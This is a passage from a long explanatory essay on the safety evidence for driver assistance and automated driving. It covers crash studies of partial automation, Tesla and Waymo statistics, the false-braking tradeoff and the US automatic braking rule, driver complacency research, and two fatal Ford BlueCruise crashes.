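| Lane-departure crashes | 25% fewer (0 to 44) | 31% fewer (7 to 49) |

The advantage was at least as large on the slower roads, so something else about these cars or their drivers was probably responsible. Headlights are one possible cause. The difference in lane departures was greatest in the dark, and Rogues of that age had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a more expensive package. Cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better headlights.

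Headlights probably aren't the whole explanation. IIHS estimates that their effect on nighttime single-vehicle crashes is about 15%, while Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways in the dark. Headlights also shouldn't make much difference to rear-end crashes, since the vehicle ahead has its own lights. People who paid extra for the system may also have driven more carefully, or in different places.

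Cicchino could study only lane-departure crashes for the BMWs because their emergency brakes differed. Cars with partial automation had 11% fewer of these crashes than cars with lane departure prevention alone, but the confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

That is a fair reading of the evidence, but the systems may still prevent crashes while they are on. The cars were early designs, and the researchers again knew only what equipment each car had, not how often drivers used it. In a trial of Volvo's system that Cicchino cites, drivers had it on for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. Suppose such a system prevented half of all lane-departure crashes while it was on, and drivers used it for a fifth of their motorway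 miles. A study comparing cars with and without the system would then find a reduction of only 10%, about the size of the BMW result that was too uncertain to count as a benefit.

Low use also limits how many crashes the systems can prevent. In 2021, only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstate highways. A perfect system that drivers used for a fifth of their interstate miles would prevent about 1% of all crashes, and guardians would have prevented some of those anyway. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) also works on ordinary roads, and drivers don't have to turn it on for each trip.

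Cicchino also cites earlier research on other makes. One study compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's partial automation system, and found no meaningful difference in crash risk on motorways. Another adjusted Tesla's figures for its older Autopilot system to account for how much of the driving was on motorways, and found a smaller advantage than Tesla had reported.

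### Tesla's own comparison

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), could prevent more types of crash because it also drives on city streets. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road. According to Electrek, Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million miles with the system on and one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver, which would make the system about eight times safer.

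Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged this comparison in a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), relying largely on a Reuters investigation. They wrote that Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag deploys, but that its national figure counts crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are less severe. Tesla argues that the towing data are the closest match in severity, but the senators point out that federal data have a separate category for airbags.

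The comparison also pits fairly new Teslas against all vehicles on American roads, many of them much older. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports that even Teslas driven manually, without active safety features, went about 855,000 miles between major collisions. Part of the gap from the national average therefore has nothing to do with Full Self-Driving. The safety engineer Philip Koopman concluded in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that none of the headline claims stood up to scrutiny.

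A comparison between Teslas avoids both of these problems. Tesla's *Article 39* compares Full Self-Driving with manual driving in Teslas that have AEB and other guardians, and in those that don't. The company prepared the paper to support approval of Full Self-Driving in Europe. The first two columns of figures below are Tesla's, and the third is one ratio divided by the other.

| Type of road in North America | Major collisions with Full Self-Driving, compared with manual driving with guardians | Compared with manual driving without guardians | Implied effect of the guardians alone |
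|---|---|---|---|
| Main roads | 69% fewer | 90% fewer | about 68% fewer |
| Busier local roads | 50% fewer | 74% fewer | about 48% fewer |
| Minor local roads | 40% fewer | 71% fewer | about 52% fewer |

At face value, guardians prevent at least about half of major collisions, and adding a supervised doer prevents roughly half of the rest. This would be the best evidence so far for the supervised doer. The collision count is also the right measure, since it includes collisions that the driver failed to prevent while supervising. The estimate for guardians is less reliable because the cars without them are mostly early models.

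The main weakness of Tesla's comparison is that drivers choose when to use Full Self-Driving. Tesla separates the results by type of road but acknowledges that it does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving is. Suppose that, on one type of road, people crash 0.2 times per million miles in easy conditions and once per million in hard ones, and that the system makes no difference to either rate. If 90% of the miles with the system on are easy, compared with half of the manual miles, there will be 0.28 crashes per million miles with the system on and 0.6 with it off. The system will seem to prevent 53% of crashes only because drivers used it in easier conditions.

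The timing of a handover also affects which crashes are attributed to the system. Tesla attributes a crash to the system if it was on at any point in the last five seconds before impact. If the system gets into trouble and the driver takes control eight seconds before the collision, the crash counts as manual driving. NHTSA's reporting rule uses a 30-second window. The senators also object that Tesla may receive no data from a car if a severe crash destroys its communications, but this could affect the manual figures as well.

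These objections leave open whether the system prevents crashes and how much of the reported benefit would remain under a better comparison. Outsiders cannot easily find out because Tesla is not a member of PARTS and, according to the senators, regularly withholds details of these crashes from the public versions of its federal reports.

### Driverless cars

If partial automation has little benefit, the cause could be poor driving by the machine or poor supervision by the person. Driverless cars help separate these explanations because nobody in the car is responsible for catching the machine's mistakes. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused a serious or fatal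 injury.

Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and for injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published this method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The results cover surface streets, not motorways, and Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles to compare deaths separately.

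IIHS has made an independent assessment, although it also relies on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. The comparison is difficult partly because Waymo has had to report tiny scrapes that most people would never mention to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them, even counting the doubtful cases.

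In about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes. Its rate per mile was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, with an interval from 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though it had only two crashes there. Crashes involving injury were 81% less frequent overall.

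Driverless cars are often empty, which explains part of the difference in injuries. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. But empty cars cannot explain the whole result, because the 68% figure includes crashes without injuries. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and its own airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Human drivers are a mixed comparison group because some have guardians and some don't. Driverless cars can be compared with guardians on the type of crash that AEB is designed for. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo had only two of these crashes, so the interval is wide, but its lower end is still 63%. AEB prevented about 49% of such crashes in the PARTS study, which used different roads and a different method.

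In a second comparison, based on insurance claims across 25 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which are more likely than older cars to have guardians. Both results suggest that Waymo's cars crash less often than cars driven by a person with a guardian, at least on the city streets where Waymo has chosen to operate.

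They do not show that driverless cars in general are safer. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, by Tesla's own measure, human drivers were about four times safer than its robotaxis. Cruise, another robotaxi company, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise did not publish the mileage researchers would need to calculate a comparable crash rate.

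Waymo's record shows that machines don't inevitably drive worse than people, but it doesn't prove that supervision holds partial automation back. Waymo's cars have far more expensive sensors than a Nissan Rogue, drive only in selected areas, and can get help from a remote worker in unusual situations. A fairer test would compare the same machine with and without a supervisor. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that 25 of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes happened while a person was supervising. But Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the supervised cars crashed more or less often per mile.

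## What do needless interventions cost?

Crash statistics show what guardians prevent, but not how often they brake needlessly. When a car brakes hard on a clear road, it frightens the driver, and the car behind may hit it. After a few such episodes, the driver may start ignoring the system or switch it off. Because crashes are so rare, even a very accurate guardian can easily intervene needlessly more often than usefully.

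### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a guardian checks ten million actions, of which one in 10,000 is dangerous. It stops 99% of the dangerous actions and wrongly stops 0.1% of the safe ones. That means it stops 990 of the 1,000 dangerous actions and about 10,000 safe ones, so only about 9% of its interventions are justified.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

$$\text{share justified}=\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)\,f}$$

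Here $p$ is the **base rate**, the share of checked occasions on which the dangerous event occurs. The guardian stops a share $h$ of dangerous actions and wrongly stops a share $f$ of safe ones. When the base rate is this low, improving $h$ hardly helps. Even if the guardian caught every dangerous action, the share of interventions that were justified would rise only to 9.1%. For half of them to be justified, the wrong stops would have to fall from 10,000 to about 990, which means lowering $f$ to about 0.01%.

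Raja Parasuraman, Peter Hancock and Olu Olofinboba applied this reasoning to collision warnings in 1997, when few cars had them. A designer who looks only at how well the detector works will miss the problem, because drivers notice how often an alarm is true.

Rear-end crashes are very rare on real roads. The United States had an average of 1.75 million a year between 2016 and 2019, according to a regulatory notice in the Federal Register (2024), and Americans drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year. That is about one crash every 1.8 million miles. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would run into the vehicle ahead about once in 150 years, so a guardian that prevents half of these crashes would save her from one every 300 years. If it also brakes needlessly once a decade, it would do so about 30 times for every crash it prevents, and most drivers would experience only the needless braking.

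### Setting the threshold

The monitor in a safety filter scores how close each action comes to danger, and the designer chooses the threshold score at which the guardian steps in. Raising the threshold reduces interruptions but lets more harm through. The table shows this tradeoff for the guardian in the example, assuming that the scores of safe and dangerous actions follow bell curves of equal width.

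| Threshold | Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 | Safe actions stopped, out of about 10 million | Share of interventions justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Medium | 45 | 1,000 | 49% |
| High | 125 | 100 | 90% |

Raising the threshold from low to medium avoids 9,000 needless interventions and adds 35 missed ones, which is worthwhile unless a missed intervention is more than about 260 times as bad as a needless one. Raising it from medium to high avoids only another 900 needless interventions and adds 80 missed ones, so it is worthwhile only if a missed intervention is less than about 11 times as bad.

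The same reasoning gives a rule for a single action. Let $P$ be the probability that the action is dangerous, given everything the sensors show. Intervening has an expected cost of $(1-P)\,C_{\text{needless}}$, and holding back has an expected cost of $P\,C_{\text{missed}}$. The guardian should therefore intervene when

$$P>\frac{C_{\text{needless}}}{C_{\text{needless}}+C_{\text{missed}}}$$

If failing to prevent a crash is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the guardian should brake whenever the probability of a crash exceeds about 0.1%. So a guardian can be well designed even if nine in ten of its interventions are needless.

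A designer can reduce both kinds of error at once only with better sensors or better predictions, which move the two bell curves further apart. The calculation also treats each needless intervention as equally harmful, however many came before it. That is unrealistic, because people change how they respond to a system after it has been wrong a few times.

### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

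Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. A driver may act when it sounds (compliance) and carry on without checking when it is silent (reliance). Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens studied the same distinction with people controlling simulated drones.

False alarms mainly weaken compliance, the driver's readiness to act on an alarm. After ten false alarms, she will react more slowly to the eleventh alarm, just as doctors learn to click past medical alerts. Misses weaken reliance, her trust that silence means safety. With a guardian, some loss of reliance is healthy, since she should be watching the road anyway. Misses may be more dangerous when they are so rare that she learns of them only in a crash, as in the Ford crashes in which automatic braking did not engage.

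A warning is useless if the driver ignores it. Emergency braking still works on a driver who has learned to ignore warnings, because the car brakes whether or not she responds. She can reject it only by switching it off.

### Which systems drivers switch off

IIHS has twice counted how many drivers do this, by checking cars that owners brought to dealerships for service. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) describes the first survey, which covered 983 cars from nine manufacturers. Only 51% had their lane systems on, while 93% had front crash prevention on, which includes collision warnings and AEB. An even earlier study of Hondas found lane departure warning on in only a third of the cars and forward collision warning on in all but one.

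A lane warning sounds whenever the car crosses a line without a turn signal, and many drivers don't signal when they change lanes. Nearly all of these crossings are deliberate and safe, so the alarm sounds often and is seldom useful. Forward collision warnings are much rarer, which may be why drivers in surveys find them less annoying.

For the second survey, reported in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) observed 2,384 cars from six manufacturers at ten dealerships around Washington, D.C., in 2023. Lane systems were on in 87% of cars. The researchers point to several changes in design.

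The share of cars with a lane system that could steer them back, as well as warn the driver, rose from 44% in the first survey to 99% in the second. After adjusting for other differences, Cox and colleagues found that drivers were 54% more likely to leave such a system on than one that only warned, though just 22 cars had a warning-only system. Many manufacturers had also replaced beeps with vibrations in the steering wheel. Hyundai and Kia, which still relied mainly on sound, had the highest share of systems switched off.

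The systems had also become harder to turn off. In the first survey, drivers could turn off nearly every lane system with one button. The exception was the Volvo XC90, whose owners had to go through several menu steps, and 86% of them had the system on. About half of the cars in the second survey used a menu, and their systems were 15% more likely to be on. Some of these drivers may still dislike the system and just not have bothered to find the setting, so higher use doesn't necessarily mean that the systems had become less annoying. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox said that the new designs were harder to turn off and "a lot less annoying".

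The rise from 51% to 87% overstates the change, because Mazdas and Volvos each made up about a third of the second sample and their owners nearly always leave the systems on. Among the four brands in both surveys, use of steering-capable systems still rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo and stayed near the maximum at Mazda. Ford drivers are a partial exception to the preference for systems that act, since only 35% let the car steer itself back into the lane and another 42% kept just the warning.

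AEB remained popular, but by 2023 most drivers had little choice about using it, because manufacturers had largely removed the option to turn it off or made it come back on each time the car started. In the 293 cars Cox and colleagues found in which it could stay off, AEB was on in 93%, and at least the collision warning was on in 96%. Ford F-150 drivers can switch the system off because equipment such as a snowplough may be fixed to the front, and 14% had done so.

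An alarm can also be unwelcome even when it is correct. About 70% of cars with a speed-limit warning had the visual version on, but only 14% of those with an audible version available had it on. A driver who hears the alert probably already knows she is speeding and doesn't think it is dangerous. Default settings explain part of the gap, since at least some Mazdas left the factory with the warning off.

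Low use may be one reason why the lane systems in the PARTS study looked so much weaker than AEB.

### Braking for nothing

False braking can be more serious than a false beep. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords after 278 complaints of unexpected automatic braking (Automotive Fleet, *NHTSA Investigates 1.7 Million Hondas for Random Braking*, 2022). According to documents hosted by autoevolution, the agency upgraded the case on 15 April 2024 to an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage of a defect investigation, and extended it to cars up to model year 2022.

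By then NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints, including 31 that alleged a crash and 50 that alleged an injury. After adding Honda's reports and removing duplicates, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to the defect. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. Many owners said dealers either could not reproduce the problem or told them the car was working normally.

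A second investigation covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 separate reports about these cars, or about one for every 620 vehicles. Three of the reports alleged a crash. The document gives the number of injury incidents as three in one place and two in another, and it records no deaths.

Neither case appears to have led to a recall, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed either investigation by late 2026. The most recent public step in the CR-V and Accord case seems to be the agency's *Information Request ID EA24002-01*, a letter it sent to Honda in July 2024.

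A jury has decided a separate class action in Honda's favour. Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord* reported in April 2026 that Honda had admitted its automatic braking system was imperfect, but argued that no system could be perfect, that imperfections did not make it legally defective, and that the owner's manual warned of its limits. Some owners said they had stopped driving their cars, though they could have turned the automatic braking off with a button.

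Complaints are a poor measure of how often false braking happens. Most drivers who experience a harmless episode probably never report it, while some who do complain may have failed to notice a real hazard. Even so, a rough comparison suggests that false braking has caused fewer crashes than AEB has prevented. Without AEB, the 295,125 Insights and Passports would run into about 1,900 vehicles a year if each were driven 12,000 miles. If their systems perform like the average in the PARTS study, they prevent nearly half of those crashes, or over 900 a year. The three reported crashes happened over several years. Even if owners reported only one in a hundred, false braking would have caused about 300 crashes in that time.

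However, the people harmed are often not the people helped. AEB benefits a driver who was about to hit a van, but when it brakes for nothing, a careful driver can be hit from behind. A regulator or court may reasonably treat a crash the machine caused as worse than one it failed to prevent, which would give needless interventions more weight in the threshold rule.

AI that drives under human supervision can also brake needlessly. Tesla drivers began reporting sudden braking in larger numbers in late 2021, and NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022. According to NHTSA, the problem arose while drivers were using Tesla's adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, and was "separate and distinct" from AEB. The agency closed the case at the end of June 2026. Its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints. Quartz (2026) reported that the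 agency cited a low demonstrated hazard and a steep fall in reports. A Tesla driver can avoid this kind of braking by driving the car herself, but AEB can brake needlessly even when she is driving.

### The dispute over the American braking rule

American carmakers first adopted automatic emergency braking (AEB) through a voluntary agreement with modest requirements. A car could qualify if it slowed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. All 20 manufacturers have now met their targets, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

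FMVSS 127, the federal standard that NHTSA issued in May 2024, is much stricter. It applies to all new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds.

| What the car must do | For a vehicle ahead | For a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the driver and brake automatically when a collision is imminent | Between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph) | Between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph) |
| Avoid any contact in track tests | At up to 100 km/h (62 mph) | In several scenarios, in daylight and darkness |

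The standard also includes two tests for false activation, and it bans a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

Carmakers object mainly to the no-contact requirement. Under the assumptions of the earlier swerving example, a guardian that must avoid any contact with a stationary van at 100 km/h has to start braking more than a second before an attentive driver would need to swerve. Toyota argued similarly in its petition to NHTSA that higher test speeds would force AEB to act earlier, and that no system could predict what the driver ahead intended to do. Volkswagen pointed out that pedestrians often change course to avoid a collision, so early braking would sometimes be needless.

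The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade group, added that more sensitive systems would brake more often for obstacles that weren't there. It also submitted a simulation in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction and the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds. The group argued that a driver following behind could not react that fast and would probably hit the car. Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h in the tests. The agency refused in November 2024, and the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

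NHTSA explained in the Federal Register that it considered fears about false braking largely speculative, because no carmaker had supplied data on how much the rule would increase it. The rule allows a car to release the brakes once the danger has passed, or to hold off braking when the driver steers sharply or presses the accelerator. If a model does brake falsely, the agency can investigate and seek a recall, as it has done before. It also expected false braking to do less harm as more of the cars behind gained good AEB, with half of the fleet meeting the standard by the sixth year.

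Allowing gentle contact would also do harm. NHTSA calculated that, among pedestrians alone, it would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, three serious ones and one death each year. The agency also had evidence that cars could pass the tests. One car priced below the market average passed almost all of them, although its maker had not designed it for the rule. The share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run of an IIHS test at 70 km/h rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year.

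The weakest part of NHTSA's case is its estimate of the harm from false braking. It had too little data to measure how often current cars brake falsely, so it assumed that cars built to the new standard would do so at the same rate, which carmakers dispute. The carmakers are right that, with the same sensors, a guardian that must miss fewer hazards will interrupt more often, as the threshold table shows. But better sensors can reduce both errors, and the rule is partly meant to force manufacturers to develop them. NHTSA also put the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, so false braking would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the rule did more harm than good.

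Drivers' reactions are harder to include in this calculation. The ban on a dedicated off switch protects people who would otherwise disable the system after one bad experience. But the owner of a car that brakes for no reason may have to put up with the fault until the manufacturer fixes it.

The trade group challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month while the new administration reviews the standard. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and giving small ones until September 2032. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had still struggled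 to avoid contact at high speed and in low light.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary because 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. Most of those systems were built for much easier tests, so the figure is weak evidence of how close they are to meeting the standard. The group also found it odd to delay the rule while the government was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

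The extension is still only a proposal, so the 2029 deadline remains in force. NHTSA is taking comments for 60 days after the proposal is formally published. It has asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops, which neither side could provide in 2024.

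## What happens to the person's attention and skill?

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to watch it less closely as they get used to it, and reminders to pay attention only partly correct this. An AI that blocks mistakes leaves the person doing the task, which gives her a reason to stay alert. She may still take more risks or lose some skill if she comes to rely on the AI, but there is less evidence for this, and it is more mixed.

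### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Attention to rare events fades quickly, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps, and to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

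People also overlook things they don't expect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, cites two laboratory studies in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both, people watched very short clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, people could usually spot it in less than half a second of footage. When only 1% did, they missed 57% of hazards. A driver who supervises partial automation sees it fail far less than 1% of the time.

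In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the classic experiment on **complacency**, which means watching an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. On a simulated cockpit display, participants had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel and watch the engine gauges for faults, all at the same time. Automation corrected most of the gauge faults, and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

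The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability caught 33% of the automation's failures, while those with alternating reliability caught 82%. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. Even at its most reliable, the automation handled about 88% of the faults, so it failed much more often than a modern car does.

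A second experiment removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people caught nearly every failure, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency in this study therefore came from how people divided their attention when they had other tasks. Drivers using partial automation officially have no other task, but they usually have a phone that can distract them.

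Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with several jobs should check a reliable gauge less often than an unreliable one, and even someone who checks it at the best possible rate will miss some faults. They are right that a person who misses a failure isn't necessarily to blame, but a car system that needs the driver to catch nearly every failure is still unsafe, because sensible drivers will look away too often.

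### Looking straight at the obstacle

Keeping the driver's eyes on the road does not fully solve the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments for Volvo. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. Then the car ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond.

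In a study by Victor and colleagues, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit an obstacle while looking at it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers conclude that drivers also have to understand that they need to act. After half an hour of faultless driving by the car, some apparently expected it to deal with the obstacle and realised too late that it would not.

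The 28% probably doesn't apply directly to public roads. People on a carmaker's test track may reasonably assume that nobody would let them crash, and a garbage bag is not worth a violent swerve. But a driver on a public road may have seen the car drive faultlessly for months rather than half an hour, which would strengthen the expectation that they won't crash.

### A month with partial automation

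IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have studied how drivers change as they get used to partial automation. For *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), researchers lent Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system, which requires hands on the wheel. Cameras recorded the drivers, and analysts noted for each second of motorway driving whether the driver was doing something that needed both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the central screen, eating or grooming.

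Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. All three were distracted more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unaided. With the system on, the first two groups were distracted more in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group was highly distracted from the start, more than 30% of the time with the system on, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

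The third group's result could mean that the more urgent reminders in its software, the newest version, failed, or it could reflect differences in the drivers and their training. For this group, the researchers had recruited people who did more motorway driving, and the training session emphasised the system's benefits, while the first two groups had heard more about its limits. With nine or ten drivers in each group, nobody can separate these explanations.

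*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) reports a steeper change in an earlier analysis of ten S90 drivers. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are corrected figures, which IIHS issued after finding errors in how it had coded the video. The 17-fold increase is less alarming than it looks, because drivers in all three groups of the later study had both hands off the wheel for less than 1% of their motorway time.

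In the other recent IIHS study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot checked drivers' attention only with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, the car flashed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel or turning a dial. If the driver did nothing, the alarms escalated, and finally the car slowed to a stop and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

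The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough, so many of the warnings were false alarms. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver caused 12 of those.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car and how to respond before a reminder escalated. In the seconds around each reminder, they also spent more time looking away from the road, doing something else, or with both hands off the wheel. The drop in escalations alone would suggest that drivers had become more attentive.

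As in Tesla's crash data, drivers chose when to turn the system on. Someone who wants to answer a message may switch on Pilot Assist first, which could explain part of the gap between assisted and unaided driving. That habit explains the change over the month less well, unless people also became more selective about when they used the system. Neither study was large enough to show whether the extra distraction caused crashes.

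One IIHS experiment, reported in 2022, suggests the opposite. About thirty people drove along a motorway while a car with a large pink teddy bear on its back overtook them several times. Afterwards, regular users of partial automation who had it on during the drive were the most likely to remember the bear. People new to the technology who had it on were no more likely to remember the bear than those who drove without it.

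Partial automation may have freed the experienced drivers to look around instead of concentrating on the lane and the car ahead. The result shows that distraction is not inevitable, at least for an hour when drivers know that researchers are interested in their driving. But remembering a pink bear is easier than noticing that the car has failed to brake. Noticing an object may also not be enough to make a driver intervene, since the drivers in the Volvo track experiment had noticed the obstacle.

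### Two Fords in the dark

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary cars at motorway speed, and three people died. Both drivers were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation. This mode works only on motorways Ford has approved, and a camera tracks the driver's eyes. Automatic emergency braking was also on in both cars, but neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

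On 24 February a 44-year-old man was on his way home from San Antonio to Houston at about 75 mph, in a 70 mph zone. It was almost ten at night, but the road was lit and traffic was light. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane, and its driver had about four times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. According to the NTSB, the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it.

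The Ford driver, who showed no signs of intoxication, was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The monitoring system had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for a total of 4 seconds and at the road for 1 second, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

Those glances were too short for him to recognise a stopped car, and he told police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all". The camera system issued a warning only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. It therefore recorded him as attentive until the impact, which killed the Honda driver.

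Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in her lane, and another driver had stopped his Hyundai Elantra behind it to help. A car ahead of her swerved round them, lost control and hit the barriers. Her Ford then struck the Elantra, and the drivers of both stationary cars died.

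The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit, and a blood test also found cannabis. The camera system recorded her as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the impact. But a photograph it took two seconds before the impact shows her left hand holding what appears to be a phone near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put a volunteer in the same position, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

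The system failed partly because of how Ford designed it. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle unless its sensors have already detected that vehicle moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking hard for a bridge would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. A driver who had watched BlueCruise slow for traffic hundreds of times had no way to learn about the limit before the crash.

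AEB had no such speed limit, but it could brake only when the radar and camera together gave a detection the highest confidence score, five on a scale from zero to five. In Philadelphia, the sensors identified the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the impact, when it was 15 metres away, and gave it a score of zero. Ford told investigators it would not expect current AEB systems to brake for a stationary car at night and at such speed.

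The low score made little difference by then. Full braking from that moment would have slowed the car by only about 7 mph, because the sensors had detected the Elantra too late. AEB, the guardian, also depended on the same radar and camera as BlueCruise, the doer, so the driver was the only independent check.

Newer automatic braking systems might do better. To pass the no-contact test in the new American braking standard, a car doing 62 mph must begin full braking roughly 146 feet from a stationary vehicle. NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph if it began full braking at that distance. The risk of a serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%. The standard doesn't require any particular speed reduction above 62 mph, so this only illustrates what is possible.

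The investigators concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. The San Antonio crash is better evidence for this because the driver was sober, had owned the car for almost 12,000 miles and understood how the system worked. In Philadelphia, drinking, speeding and phone use could have caused the same crash in a car without BlueCruise, although the system let the driver travel 27 mph over the limit without touching the wheel or pedals.

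In a statement published by ArcaMax, Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol a key factor in "these incidents". It promised to consider the recommendations seriously. In San Antonio, however, the impaired driver was in the stopped Honda, not the Ford. The lack of equipment failures is also a weak defence, because the investigators mostly criticised Ford's design of the system. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that NHTSA had three open investigations of BlueCruise at the time.

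BlueCruise drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles by the autumn of 2026, as Iulian Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. We can therefore infer little from two crashes about how dangerous the system is on average.

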